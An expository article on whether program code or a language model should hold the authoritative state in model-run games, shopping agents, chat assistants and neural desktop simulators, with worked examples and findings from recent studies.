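# Who should hold the authoritative state when a language model runs an interactive system

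## What authoritative state is and who can hold it

Authoritative state is the record that determines what is true in a computer system when sources disagree. If a bank customer remembers a balance of £200 but the bank's ledger shows £180, the balance is £180 until the bank corrects the ledger. Most software keeps such a record, usually in a database, and ordinary program code protects it by accepting only certain requests and carrying them out by fixed rules.

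A language model, a program that takes in text and continues it, complicates the arrangement. Developers now use these models to run games, shops and service desks. A person types a request in ordinary words, and the model may reply "You have 30 gold left" or "I have placed your order". Both sentences appear to come from a record, but a model can write them even if no record exists.

The designer of such a system has to choose where to keep the authoritative state. With *engine-owned state*, ordinary program code, called the engine, stores the state and alone determines how it changes, using fixed rules. The model interprets requests, proposes actions and narrates results. With *model-held state*, the model's output or internal memory is itself the record. In a *mixed design*, the model writes changes as structured data (text in a fixed format that a program can read), and a program accepts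 or rejects them.

### State, action, transition and observation

Two short formulas describe all of these systems:

s' = T(s, a)

o = O(s)

The letter s stands for the state at the start of a turn, such as 30 gold, an empty bag and a sword on the merchant's table. The letter a stands for an action, such as buying the sword. The transition function T takes the state and the action and returns s', the state afterwards. The user sees only an observation o, which the function O produces from the current state. In a text game the observation is mostly *narration*, the text or picture that shows the user what happened.

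In *Orchestrated Reality*, Huang, Li and Fang (2026) build a language-model game world from these same pieces. Their state is a tree of small structured files, one for each town, character or quest, and the player receives only a narrated view of it. They treat the transition and the observation as probabilistic because a model helps compute both, and the same state and action can lead to different results on different runs. They write the transition as F: S × A → Δ(S), where S is the set of possible states, A is the set of actions and Δ(S) is the set of probability distributions over states. The T above is the special case in which only one outcome is possible.

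The formulas separate describing the state from changing it, a distinction that fluent prose blurs. O reads the state and only T can change it, so a sentence such as "the merchant hands you the sword" does not put a sword in the bag. Huang and colleagues argue that nearly all existing language-model games ignore this distinction and let the narrator assert facts in free prose, with no checked record underneath. Their diagnosis comes from their own work in progress, which about five people have tried informally, and they did not survey the field.

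A request also does not change the state by itself. *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM* (2026) formally describes a story game in which the player's input is "only a proposal". A manager component takes the current world and the input, which may be silence, and selects a sequence of operations to apply in order. If the sequence is empty, the world stays the same. From here on, *proposal* means a change that the model has requested but that has not yet taken effect, which comes one step after the player's input. The *commit* is the step that makes the change part of the authoritative state.

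### What a model keeps between calls

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Anything it needs from an earlier call must be supplied again in its context window, the text it can take in at once. OpenAI describes each text generation request to its models as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic tells developers that they must send the full conversation each time. A chat program can seem to remember last week's conversation because the software around the model stored it and supplied some of it again. Anthropic also has a trial feature that stores a conversation on its servers so that the developer sends only the new messages, but the stored thread expires five minutes after the last request.

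According to Anthropic's documentation, developers may write replies in the model's name and submit them as earlier turns. The sender can therefore shorten, correct or invent the transcript, and the model has no separate memory to compare it with.

When the model holds the state and no other record exists, s is the transcript, which grows with every turn until the software has to cut or summarise it. Some details are lost, and others remain but stop influencing what the model writes. The result is *state drift*, in which the model's account gradually departs from what happened earlier. Drift can also occur alongside a well-kept record, in details the record does not cover. In one 24-turn session of their own system, Huang and colleagues saw a character's missing finger move between the left hand and the right, a kind of detail their files did not track.

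A model acts on things outside the text through *tool calls*. The developer describes some functions to the model, the model writes the name of one with its arguments in a fixed format, and a program runs the function and puts the result into the context window. The model still only produces text. Who holds the state depends largely on which functions the developer offers. With `buy(item)`, the code looks up the price and calculates the new balance, which fits engine-owned state. With `set_gold(amount)`, the model calculates the balance and the code only stores it. A system built on `set_gold` is a mixed design if some program can reject the number. Otherwise, the model holds the state, even though the number is stored in a database.

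Transactions and event logs are older ideas from database engineering. A *transaction* is a group of changes that takes effect as a whole or not at all, so that a buyer cannot lose the gold without getting the sword. An *event log* is an append-only list of committed changes, and a program can rebuild the state by applying them in order from the beginning. A program cannot simply erase a change made outside the system, such as a card payment. It has to offset the change with a later *compensating action*, such as a refund.

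### Four decisions in every turn

When a user types a sentence, something has to decide what the user meant, whether the action is allowed, what its effects are, and how to describe the result. A single model call can do all of this in one paragraph, but it is then hard to tell where a mistake came in. Some builders separate the steps. Bicking (2025) treats rewriting the player's input and resolving the action separately in a text adventure called Intra. According to Góngora, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026), in *World-State Transformations for Neuro-symbolic Interactive Storytelling*, Xie and colleagues went further in 2025 by training one model to detect invalid actions and another to generate the outcomes of valid ones.

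Splitting the work among several models, or having them produce structured output, still leaves the work with models. *EvolvingWorld* (2026), a framework for simulated stories, uses a model as "world-state update judge". After each interaction, the model decides whether anything lasting has changed, and if so it writes out the complete new state instead of a list of differences. The model is prompted to be conservative, since most interactions should change nothing. Its output is structured data that a program can store, but the model still judges the effects of each interaction. A design is mixed when it has a *validator*, a program (or sometimes a second model) that decides whether a proposal may be committed.

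The three designs then differ as follows.

| Decision | Engine-owned state | Model-held state | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user meant | Model | Model | Model |
| Whether the action is allowed | Engine | Model | Validator, as far as its checks reach; beyond them, the model |
| What the effects are | Engine | Model | Model, subject to rejection |
| How to tell the result | Model | Model | Model |

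The model interprets requests and narrates in every column, so an engine gives no protection against a misread request. In a playtest by Góngora and colleagues, a player in a room with a grey hammer and a green one wrote, in Spanish, "I grab the other hammer", and the model failed to identify which hammer the player meant. Rules about hammers would not have helped, because the answer was in the earlier dialogue, which the system had not kept in memory.

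### One purchase in three designs

A player has 30 gold, and a merchant is selling a sword for 40. The player types, "I pay with the 50 gold I found yesterday."

Suppose an engine owns the state. The model reads the sentence and proposes `buy(sword)`. The engine rejects the purchase because the balance of 30 is less than the price of 40, so s' = s. The remark about yesterday has no effect, because the engine has no rule that gives players gold for mentioning it. The model receives the rejection and writes that the merchant shakes her head. It might instead write, wrongly, that she hands over the sword. The player would then have read something false, but the bag would still be empty on the next turn, and a status bar that reads the balance directly from the engine would show 30 throughout.

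If the model holds the state, the only record is the story so far. Suppose an earlier passage gives the player 30 gold, and the player now tries to buy a 40-gold sword, claiming to have found 50 gold yesterday. The model may rely on the earlier passage and refuse the sale. It may also accept the claim, since a character in a story who mentions a find has usually found something, and have the merchant hand over the sword. The player then has 40 gold left if the 50 was on top of the 30, or 10 if the 50 was everything the player had. Unless the narration states the balance, nothing in the system determines it, and a later turn could use either figure.

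The player may be telling the truth if yesterday's session included a purse of 50 gold and the passage has since dropped out of the context window. In that case, the model would be wrong to refuse the claim, and if it agreed, it would be right only by luck. An engine's authoritative record would settle the dispute, but that record can be incomplete. If the model narrated the purse yesterday but never called the function that records it, the engine will refuse the claim even though the player read about the money on the screen.

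In a mixed design, the validator might check only that no balance falls below zero. If the model writes "gold minus 40, sword plus 1", the balance would be 30 − 40 = −10, so the validator rejects the update. But if the model has accepted the player's claim and writes "gold plus 50, gold minus 40, sword plus 1", the balance would be 30 + 50 − 40 = 40, so the validator allows it. The player ends up with the sword and 40 gold, ten more than before the purchase.

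The validator worked as written. It tested whether the final balance was possible, and nobody had written a rule about where gold may come from. If the model lists the same changes with the payment first, a validator that tests the balance after every step will reject them, while one that treats the list as a transaction and tests only the end result will accept them. A second model used as the validator might reject the unexplained 50 gold, as a human referee would, or it might equally accept the story as plausible, as the model that wrote the changes did.

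A developer can close this gap by requiring every gain of gold to point to an entry in the event log, such as a chest the player opened. More rules can close other gaps. With enough rules, the validator works out the effects itself, and the mixed design is effectively an engine. The difference between the two is a matter of degree, so describing a system as one where "the model proposes and the program checks" tells readers little unless they know what the program checks.

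### From Zork to the world-update problem

Story games needed a way to decide what happened long before language models existed, and for a long time program code was the only practical option. Four programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began the text adventure Zork in 1977. Players typed commands such as "get lamp" or "put the lamp and sword in the case". A part of the program called the parser matched the words to an action, and a routine written in advance for that action changed the world. "Get lamp" worked only where there was a lamp. When the parser could not make sense of a sentence, the game asked the player to type something else. Because program code made all of these decisions, players could do only what the programmers had anticipated.

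*From Masks to Worlds* (2025), a survey of simulated worlds, describes the world of such games as a fixed puzzle and says a fundamental shift came when language models themselves became the world engine. The best-known early case is AI Dungeon. According to Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020), the programmer Nick Walton released it in December 2019 with OpenAI's GPT-2 as its storytelling engine, and by his count 100,000 people played in the first week. An earlier version had offered players a list of possible actions, but the December release let them type anything, and the model wrote what happened next. The game had no inventory table or map to support the model's text.

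Latitude, the company that Walton co-founded to run the game, has a help page titled *Why does the AI forget or mix things up?* It advises players to put important facts into a Memory field, which always stays in the context window, but adds that even this does not work every time. When it fails, players can ask for a new reply or edit the text by hand, so in that sense the player has final authority over the record in AI Dungeon. Latitude's *What is the Memory System?* concedes that a player's choices become meaningless if the AI forgets them after a few thousand tokens (the word fragments in which models measure text).

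*PAYADOR*, by Góngora, Chiruzzo and colleagues, defines the *world-update problem* in interactive fiction as finding the state that results from the current state of the world and the actions a player wants to perform. Solving it means computing the transition function T when the action a arrives as free text and may be something no programmer foresaw. Zork solved the problem by restricting the actions a player could take, while AI Dungeon removed that restriction and left T to the model.

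The same researchers recorded a failure in an AI Dungeon session on 15 April 2024. A player tried to use a bazooka, and the game twice replied that there was none in the inventory. When the player insisted, the game treated the bazooka as a usable weapon. As with the 50 gold, there was no record outside the text, so the two earlier denials carried no more weight than the player's third attempt.

They then tried a similar claim on their own program, which asks a model to predict changes to a small structured world and checks them before applying them. (Their 2026 paper develops the idea into world-state transformations, preprogrammed changes that the model selects from a list.) The player said she was leaving her bazooka on the floor. The model predicted a bazooka in the mansion hall, and the narrator, a separate call to the model, wrote that it fell to the floor. The program looked in the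 player's inventory, found no bazooka and changed nothing. When it described the world from the record on the next turn, the bazooka was gone. In another test, though, a player with no key typed "I go to the kitchen" in front of a locked door. The model predicted the move, and the program allowed it.

These are single demonstrations with an early version of Google's Gemini, so they don't measure how often 2026 models fail. They do show both outcomes of the sword example in working software. The inventory check stopped one false claim, but recording a door as locked did not stop the other.

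Latitude has since built a second game, Voyage, with a different design. Its April 2026 announcement, *Voyage Launches the First AI-Native RPG Platform, Signaling the Future of Gaming*, describes a "deterministic system that governs world state" and tracks health, inventory and currency so that the model cannot hallucinate them away. This is the company's account of its own product. Latitude still sells AI Dungeon, in which the model holds the player's gold.

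## The case for an engine that owns the state

The argument for engine-owned state starts from a weakness of language models as referees. Góngora and colleagues wrote in their 2024 paper introducing PAYADOR that models tend to satisfy the player's expectations, even if that means drastically changing the story's world for no good reason. They considered the models' failure to detect when they do this a bigger problem.

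Program code applies a rule the same way every time. A rule that blocks any purchase that costs more than the balance will work on the first turn and on the thousandth, however the player words the request, and the developer can test it before release. A false sentence in the narration does not change the balance.

*An Initial Design for Generative Game Mechanics via LLM Function Emulation* (Spendlove and Kline, 2026) describes a small dungeon game that shows what can happen when a rule isn't written in code. Fixed code moves a knight around a grid and handles the inventory. Llama 3.3, an older model from Meta, decides how much damage each side deals in a fight by choosing one of five words from "none" to "fatal", and the program converts the word into a share of the fighter's health. In tests with weak and strong enemies, the player always dealt some damage and never took more than "medium",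 though nobody had asked for this. Replacing a small knife with a large dragon-slaying sword did not make the difference that Spendlove and Kline expected. They welcome the bias towards the player as a design decision that the model contributed. A developer who wants rules to hold would worry that the bias appears nowhere in the program and could change with the next model.

Supporters also point out that an engine's state is ordinary data, so a program can save it to disk tonight and resume from it next week. PAYADOR rebuilds its prompt from the current record on every turn. It discards the previous prompt, describes in plain sentences where the player is and what is in the room, and sends this description to the model with the new input. A week's break therefore makes no difference to the model, and a mistake in yesterday's narration does not carry over. The prompt covers only what the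 player can see or reach, so it stays short even if the world is large. However, anything the record leaves out is lost by the next turn, as with the player's "other hammer".

### A game master that calls functions

A system gets more of this protection when its code makes more of the decisions. In *You Have Thirteen Hours in Which to Solve the Labyrinth*, Song, Zhu and Callison-Burch (2024) describe an early system that left many decisions to the model. They had GPT-4, now several generations old, run a tabletop game based on the film *Labyrinth*, in which players have thirteen hours of game time to cross a maze and defeat the Goblin King.

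Their program keeps the state in ordinary variables. Some describe the scene, including its characters, objects and conditions for success or failure, and others describe each player's traits, flaws and inventory. The model can use fourteen functions. One rolls dice, and the other thirteen change the state, such as `add_item` and `create_npc` (an NPC is a character no player controls).

On each turn, the program sends the model the chat history, the state, the function definitions and a selection of the game's rules. The model can make several tool calls in a row before it replies to the players in prose. In one example, a player who owns a Super Strength potion tries to drink a Super Speed potion. The model calls `use_item`, and the call fails because the code finds no Super Speed potion in the inventory.

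The functions differ in how much they leave to the model. For a risky action, the model sets a difficulty and the code rolls a six-sided die. The action succeeds if the roll equals or exceeds the difficulty, so the chance of success at difficulty 5 is 1/3. A helpful trait lets the player roll two dice and keep the higher, which raises the chance to 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9. The model cannot change these odds once it has set the difficulty, but it could double the basic chance to 2/3 by setting the difficulty at 3 instead. With `add_item`, the model determines what the player gains and the code only stores it, much like `set_gold` in the earlier example. The Labyrinth engine controls the dice rolls and can check what a player is carrying, but the model determines most of what enters the record.

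To test the design, Song and colleagues had GPT-4 play both the game master and the players in 24 scenes, each under six settings. Seven people rated samples of the game master's replies from 1 to 5 for consistency (agreement with the story and state so far) and reliability (keeping to the rules and turning down invalid moves). In a separate test of 30 short cases, the researchers gave three of the settings a starting state and a dialogue and compared the resulting state with the correct one.

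| What the game master had | Consistency | Reliability | Interest | Correct state updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State, dice function and state functions | 4.39 | 3.95 | 3.77 | 42% |
| State and dice function | 3.98 | 3.65 | 3.40 | Not tested |
| State and state functions | 3.36 | 3.27 | 3.44 | 46% |
| State that GPT-4 rewrote itself | 3.70 | 3.63 | 2.94 | 27% |
| State that never changed after the start | 3.42 | 3.36 | 2.80 | Not tested |
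| Chat history only | 3.69 | 3.86 | 3.36 | Not tested |

The setting with the full set of functions scored highest on all three ratings. Its lead in consistency was statistically significant against every setting except dice alone. Its lead in reliability over the bare chat history was not significant (p = 0.74). Song and colleagues noticed that the game master without a record quoted the rules and corrected players more often, which made it look strict whether or not the corrections were right.

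Part of the advantage came from code that could finish a step and keep the game moving, which had little to do with record-keeping. Without a dice function, players and game master often got stuck waiting for a roll that never came. With state functions but no dice function, the model called functions too often and introduced new events before the old ones were settled.

In the last column, which bears more directly on who should hold the state, calling functions beat having GPT-4 rewrite the state, but even the best setting got fewer than half of the cases right. Song and colleagues suspect that the model sometimes treated a dice roll as the end of the matter and never called the function to record the outcome. The percentages come from a 2024 model and are weak evidence about current ones, but the design itself still allows a model to leave an event unrecorded, like yesterday's purse of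 gold.

### Changes written in advance

World-state transformations, which Góngora and colleagues tested in their May 2026 paper, give the model a shorter list of changes to choose from. Programmers wrote three kinds of change in advance: moving an object, opening a blocked passage and moving the player. The model reads the state and the player's sentence, then fills in a line for each kind. If a player writes that she will keep the toy car in her bag and go back to the mansion, the model should answer that the car is in the inventory and the player is in the mansion hall. The code checks these lines against the recorded state and carries out the ones that pass. It also decides when a scenario is finished, by testing whether a particular object or character is in the right place.

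Song and colleagues had used simulated players, so Góngora and colleagues recruited eight people to play two scenarios live. Half played in English and half in Spanish. Half played with Meta's Llama 3 70B and half with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both models were released in 2024 and are well behind today's. All eight players finished both scenarios.

In the first scenario, a girl called Emma has to fetch her turtle from a locked garden and take it to the kitchen. The record includes Emma's nickname for the turtle, Hojita, and many players used it, as in "I place Hojita in the kitchen". The model sometimes used it too, writing that Hojita had moved. The code had an object for the turtle but none called Hojita, so it rejected a correct move. The researchers counted fifteen errors in moving objects in this scenario and traced all of them to the nickname.

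Another seven errors came from the engine alone. Its code always moves objects first, then opens passages, then moves the player. Several players wanted to walk to the kitchen and put the turtle down there, which requires moving the player first. The model proposed the right changes, but the engine applied them in the wrong order. A fixed rule that mishandles a situation will do so every time, but a programmer who finds the error can fix it once for everyone.

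The second scenario produced a more serious failure. A gaucho, a South American cowboy, has to free a man from a cell by solving a riddle. Two players gave wrong answers and the cell opened anyway. The correct answer was in the record and in the model's prompt. The prompt also included an instruction not to open a passage merely because a player claimed to be going through it; the player first had to do something such as solve a puzzle. But the program relied on the model to judge the answers. The model accepted the wrong ones and listed the cell as open, and the code carried out the change.

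An engine therefore protects only the decisions it makes itself. In this pilot, the code decided whether an object existed, and when a player tried to improvise an item that was not in the record, the code rejected it. The model decided whether the riddle was solved, and it accepted wrong answers from two players, which opened the cell, even though the record contained the correct answer. Those two players are among the eight who finished, so the completion rate is a poor guide to whether the rules held.

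The program could prevent this by checking whether the player's answer exactly matches the stored one. That check would have kept the cell shut, but it would also reject correct answers in different words, as it rejected Hojita. A developer can list nicknames and alternative answers, but players will eventually write something that is not on the list. This loss of freedom is the standing objection to fixed rules. One player got into Emma's garden through a window that appeared only in the description of the kitchen, bypassing the lock. Góngora and colleagues count this as creativity, which is probably right for a story, but a shop would want to investigate a customer who bypassed its rules this way.

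The pilot had eight players and no comparison group playing without an engine, so it cannot measure how much the engine helped. It is more useful for showing where errors enter.

### The merchant's cart

Shops have more to lose from a wrong update, and the main specification for purchases through AI agents leaves the model very little to decide. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open standard created by Stripe, OpenAI and Meta, defines how agents buy things from businesses for people (Stripe, *Agentic Commerce Protocol*). An agent can create, look up, change, complete or cancel a checkout session, and each of these actions is a request to the merchant's own system.

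The documents explicitly assign the cart state to the merchant. OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* requires the merchant's response to include "a rich, authoritative cart state". The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Checkout* reference likewise says that every call returns the latest authoritative state, and it leaves inventory, prices, tax and payment processing under the merchant's control.

The format of the requests supports this division. To put something in the cart, the agent sends a product identifier and a quantity, much as a model calls `buy(sword)` in a game. It can add an address and choose a delivery option, but the request has no field for a price. According to the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Getting started for Sellers*, the agent may pass on a discount code, and the seller returns the discount it has applied. The guide makes sellers responsible for calculating every amount and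 for recalculating the totals after each change.

OpenAI gives a worked example in US cents. An item costs 300, tax is 30 and standard delivery is 100, so the merchant returns a total of 430. The agent then sends only the identifier of the express option, which costs 500, and the merchant returns 300 + 30 + 500 = 830. The total would still be 830 if the agent promised free express delivery.

An authoritative figure can still be wrong. In the same example, the entry for the item gives its subtotal as 0, while the list of totals gives a subtotal of 300. This is surely a slip in the documentation, but real merchants' software can contain similar errors. The protocol would make the merchant's figure official even if it were wrong, so the merchant has to get it right.

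The merchant can also refuse a request. It may report that an item is out of stock or that the bank declined the card, and it rejects an attempt to complete a session that is already complete. However, it cannot reject a request that is valid but mistaken. For example, the list of items in an update replaces the whole previous list. If a customer with a tent in the cart asks for a stove as well, and the agent sends only the stove, the merchant's system will remove the tent, recalculate the tax and return a consistent cart containing only the stove.

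Since each response contains the full cart, the agent or the customer may notice that the tent is missing. Current products rely on the customer to notice. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (13 November 2026) describes a way for agents to pay without seeing the card details, with a security check for every purchase. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that users review the items, see the total and approve the payment, for example with a fingerprint. Steele adds that the aim is to eventually give the agents more control. A customer who no longer reads the list will not notice that the tent is missing until the parcel arrives.

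In March 2026, OpenAI conceded in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* that the first version of Instant Checkout, its feature for buying inside ChatGPT, had not been flexible enough, and it let merchants use their own checkouts instead. It now recommends that developers have customers pay on the merchant's own site. The merchant kept the record of the order both before and after the change.

### Apps and service desks

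OpenAI gives similar advice for apps of all kinds inside ChatGPT, which connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for models to reach outside tools and data. OpenAI's *Add UI to your MCP server* divides an app's state into three kinds and assigns none of them to the model. The page labels business data, such as tasks and tickets, authoritative and assigns it to the developer's server or an outside service. Temporary display choices, such as which row the user has selected, belong to the screen component. Preferences that must last between conversations belong in storage that the developer controls.

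When a user changes something, the component calls a tool on the server. The server validates the request, updates the data and returns a new authoritative snapshot, which the component displays. The advice is sound, but one of the page's own code samples still lets the model change what the user sees. One tool rolls a die on the server and a second displays the result, but the model has to copy the number from the first to the second. The display tool checks that the number is a whole number of at least 1, but does not compare it with the roll, or even with the number of sides. If the model copied a 2 as a 5, the screen would show a 5. That error would be harmless in a demonstration, but a developer who passed account balances the same way would be trusting the model to copy them correctly.

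Customer-service software often goes further and doesn't let the model word the replies. Rasa, which makes tools for building chat assistants, calls its design CALM (Conversational AI with Language Models). Developers write each task as a *flow*, which Rasa describes as setting out what the assistant has to ask the user, what data it has to fetch from other systems and how the next step depends on the answers. The model acts as what Rasa calls a "command generator". Its prompt contains the conversation, the relevant flows and the *slots*, which are named blanks for details such as an amount.

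Suppose a bank customer types "send 100 to my sister". The model translates this into commands such as `StartFlow("transfer_money")` and `SetSlot(transfer_amount, 100)`, both examples from Rasa's *Designing the Logic Behind Conversations*. A program called the dialogue manager then follows the transfer flow, asks for any missing details, contacts the bank's systems and sends the replies. If the customer changes the subject or corrects the amount, the model issues new commands, and ready-made flows handle the interruption.

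*ADL* (2025), which presents a rival language for building chatbots, examines a retail-banking assistant made with Rasa that can transfer money, check balances and block cards. According to the paper, developers have to define the assistant's responses explicitly, along with the flows and conversation states. If the flow sends the developer's message "Your transfer is complete" only after the bank confirms the transfer, no model can announce a transfer that never happened. The game masters lacked this safeguard. The assistant will sound less natural, but most bank customers would accept that.

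The published evidence for CALM supports using a model to interpret requests, but does not test whether code should hold the state. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning*, by Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues at Rasa (2024), reports that CALM took developers significantly less effort than established methods and coped with conversations that were extremely hard for older systems. It also compares CALM with assistants that sort each message into one of a fixed set of intentions, but those assistants run on program code too. The case for code holding the state rests on the simpler argument that a model limited to issuing commands cannot edit an account.

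The model can still issue the wrong command when an engine owns the state. If a customer with 2,000 in the account types 50 and the model sets the amount to 500, the transfer breaks no rule, and the bank's record will accurately show that 500 has gone. A flow can guard against this by stating the transfer amount and asking the customer to confirm it before any money moves.

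## The case for letting the model's output be the state

An engine can respond only to what its programmers anticipated, and a list of nicknames such as Hojita is never complete. Supporters of model-held state would rather use the model's output as the record, so that nobody has to write the rules in advance and every input gets some response. The system also improves whenever a better model replaces the old one, so some supporters expect engines to become unnecessary eventually.

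When the model's output is the only state, the narration can't contradict a separate record, as it can with an engine. Whatever the player reads is what happened. The window into Emma's garden, which only the description of the kitchen mentioned, would have been as much a part of the state as the lock.

But a single account can still contradict itself, so how well these systems work depends on how long the account stays consistent.

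### Text worlds

In AI Dungeon, a player can try to bribe a ghost or open a bakery in the dungeon, and the story continues. Model-held state is often good enough for a person playing alone, because nobody else depends on the record and the player can edit it.

Researchers also use language models to simulate the environments in which they train agents. An agent learning to shop online needs many practice runs, but on a real site it would place real orders, and programmers would need time to build a realistic copy. A language model can stand in for the site. The agent writes an action, such as a search for a tent, and the model writes the page that might come back. The transcript is the state, and the researchers can discard it after each run. *NeuralOS* (Rivard, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar reason for simulating a computer desktop, where agents can practise without issuing real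 system commands.

An agent trained in a simulator learns from the simulator's mistakes, even though they cost no customer any money. If a simulated merchant sells a 40-gold sword to an agent with 30 gold, the agent learns to attempt purchases it cannot afford. The simulator's accuracy therefore limits how well the training works, and researchers have measured that accuracy separately.

### Interfaces with no application behind them

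In September 2025, Anthropic applied the idea to a graphical interface in Imagine with Claude, a short-lived research preview. The user saw a desktop with windows and buttons whose behavior no programmer had decided in advance, and Claude wrote each new piece of the interface in response to what the user did.

Suppose a user of such a system asks for a budget planner and clicks "Add expense". In ordinary software, the click runs a function that somebody wrote. Here the model uses the button's label and the rest of the screen to write what a budget planner would plausibly show next. The button works even though it did not exist a minute earlier. However, the model also writes the total at the bottom of the page, and nothing guarantees that it matches the expenses unless the model has written code to add them up.

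Imagine with Claude produced structured text that a browser could display. Other researchers go further and have a neural network draw the whole screen, with no text or program underneath.

### The hidden state as the running program

Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Computers*, set out the most ambitious version of this idea. They work at Meta AI and King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, and they propose to make the model itself the running computer, where today's agents operate an ordinary computer from outside. Two formulas describe their design:

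h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t, u_t)

x_{t+1} ~ G(h_t)

Here x_t is the picture on the screen at step t, and u_t is what the user does, such as pressing a key. The hidden state h_t is a large set of numbers inside the network. F combines the previous hidden state, the current picture and the user's action into a new hidden state. G turns that state into a probability distribution over possible next pictures, and ~ means the system draws one picture from the distribution. The hidden state is the running program, so it has to hold everything an ordinary computer would keep in memory, such as which files are open and what the user has typed.

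F does the job of the transition function T, and G does the job of the observation function O. Training sets both from recordings of people and programs using computers, so nobody writes either function. As a result, no one can look up a bank balance in h_t. If the balance is there at all, it is spread across many numbers that also encode other things.

Unlike an engine, the formulas also use the current picture x_t as one of the inputs to F, so what the system has just drawn helps determine what is true next. A sword drawn by mistake may still be there in the next step, whereas an engine's separate record would prevent this.

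Zhuge and colleagues present this as a change in the "source of truth". They place an AI agent's source of truth in outside environments, tools and records of the work so far, and a neural computer's inside the learned system. Part of their argument for the change is that every use of a computer produces a record of inputs and their effects, and that such records are far more plentiful than well-written code. A network trained on enough records of spreadsheets changing as people type into the cells might learn the underlying rule and apply it to a new spreadsheet. They also argue that conventional programs are exact but brittle when the input is noisy or doesn't fit the programmer's assumptions, and that learned systems cope better.

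Researchers tested the idea by training an existing video generator, Wan2.1, on recordings of computer screens. One prototype draws a command-line terminal, a window in which a user types commands and reads the results as text. It starts from a first frame and a written description of the session, then generates the frames that follow. Its training data included about 1,100 hours of public terminal recordings. The other prototype draws a desktop and responds to mouse and keyboard actions.

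The researchers tested both prototypes on recorded inputs rather than with live users, so the tests could not show how well the system would recover from its own mistakes. A live user reacts to what is on the screen. If the system drew the wrong file name, a user might click on it, and the system would then have to continue from that error.

Much of the terminal's text was wrong, although it looked convincing. After 60,000 training steps, character accuracy was 54%, as measured by software that reads text from images, and 31% of lines matched the real terminal exactly. Zhuge and colleagues rightly treat this as progress, since the figures before training were 3% and 1%. The terminal would still be frustrating to use, because roughly seven lines in ten contained an error or appeared in the wrong place.

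Zhuge and colleagues also gave the terminal prototype 100 arithmetic problems, and it got 4% right. Wan2.1 without the extra training got none, Google's Veo 3.1 got 2% and OpenAI's Sora 2 got 71%. When they then changed the prompt but not the network, the prototype's score rose to 83%.

This does not prove that the network had learned to add. About half of the arithmetic captions in its training data had included the correct answer, so the network had practised drawing answers it was given. A new prompt can also contain strong hints, or even an answer worked out by a separate text system. Zhuge and colleagues therefore read the result only as evidence that the prototype follows instructions and faithfully draws what the prompt describes. If another system did the sums, part of the transition function had moved outside the hidden state, whereas a neural computer is meant to keep it inside.

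Developers of such a system don't have to write its rules, but the desktop results show that they do have to choose and prepare examples that teach the right ones. The prototype drew the cursor accurately 8.7% of the time when the training data gave the cursor's position only as coordinates, and 98.7% of the time when the researchers also supplied a picture of the cursor at each position. Training on about 110 hours of purposeful computer use by Anthropic's Claude also produced better results than training on about 1,400 hours of random clicking and typing.

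Zhuge and colleagues also describe what a mature neural computer would need. Its behavior must change only through explicit updates, not silently through ordinary use, and people must be able to replay its history and roll it back. The researchers list these requirements among the unsolved problems, alongside reliable handling of symbols. Databases and ordinary programs already provide much of what they ask for, so even committed supporters of model-held state want some of the guarantees an engine provides.

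### NeuralOS and the missing folder

NeuralOS, by Rivard and colleagues, is an earlier attempt to replace a desktop with a neural network. It imitates a small version of Ubuntu (a common Linux operating system) with four applications, and people can use it live through a web page.

Rivard and colleagues split the work between two networks. A *recurrent neural network*, which updates a memory of fixed size at every step, tracks which windows are open and what the user has done. A *diffusion model*, which makes an image by gradually removing noise, draws the next screen from that memory. They compare this to the way an operating system separates its core from the program that draws the desktop. They trained the networks on about 122,000 recordings of a real desktop, each 30 seconds long, or roughly 1,000 hours in total.

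Because the memory is fixed in size, NeuralOS needs about 12 gigabytes for this component however long the session lasts. The team had first used a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, whose memory use grows with every new picture. In a comparison, a transformer of similar size ran out of memory on the longest sequence. But a fixed memory cannot hold an unlimited history, so the network has to drop some information before it is clear what will matter later.

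Rivard and colleagues tested this by creating a folder, closing the file manager and opening it again after a delay. They ran the same test without creating a folder. The delays in seconds below assume 15 frames per second, the rate of the training recordings.

| Delay before reopening | Created folder still there | No folder appeared when none was created |
|---|---|---|
| 64 pictures (about 4 seconds) | 52% | 97% |
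| 128 pictures (about 9 seconds) | 60% | 100% |
| 256 pictures (about 17 seconds) | 62% | 98% |

The NeuralOS paper presents this as evidence of long-term memory. That is partly justified, because the delay in the training examples was only 8 pictures and performance did not get worse with longer delays. NeuralOS also hardly ever invented a folder. But a user would judge it differently, since the new folder disappears about four times in ten, even after 17 seconds. An ordinary file system records the folder on disk and reads that record whenever the user opens the window. NeuralOS has no such record, so a folder that the network fails to draw is gone.

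NeuralOS showed similar weaknesses in wider tests. The researchers sorted significant screen changes, such as a menu opening, into 73 types and checked whether NeuralOS produced the right type. It did so 37.7% of the time, compared with 1.4% for always guessing the most common type. Some mismatches were harmless, because a window on a real computer may also close slightly earlier or later. The true error rate is therefore lower than 62.3%, but the test does not measure how much lower.

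NeuralOS is also unreliable with exact symbols. It has trouble showing the characters a user types in a terminal. The figure it shows for free disk space changes when it should not, because NeuralOS draws plausible digits instead of reading the figure from the disk as a real desktop does.

Even so, people were only slightly better than chance at telling NeuralOS from a real desktop in clips of up to 20 seconds. This is impressive, but it is also a reason to be careful about relying on such a system, because a screen can look right when the state behind it is wrong.

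Training can also teach rules that nobody intended. When Rivard and colleagues trained NeuralOS only on recordings of an AI agent using the desktop, it learned to close a window when the cursor moved towards the close button, even without a click. They corrected this by adding random mouse movements to the training data. Unlike the turtle game, NeuralOS had no line of code to correct, so the researchers had to change the examples and check whether the behaviour changed too.

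The strongest demonstration in favour of the approach is that researchers added an application, the shooting game Doom, to NeuralOS by training it on artificial sessions. Nobody had installed Doom on the computers that produced the desktop recordings. The researchers edited a Doom icon into pictures of the desktop, inserted double-clicks on it, and followed them with recordings of the game being played. After training on these sessions, NeuralOS could open Doom, respond to the player's controls and close the game again.

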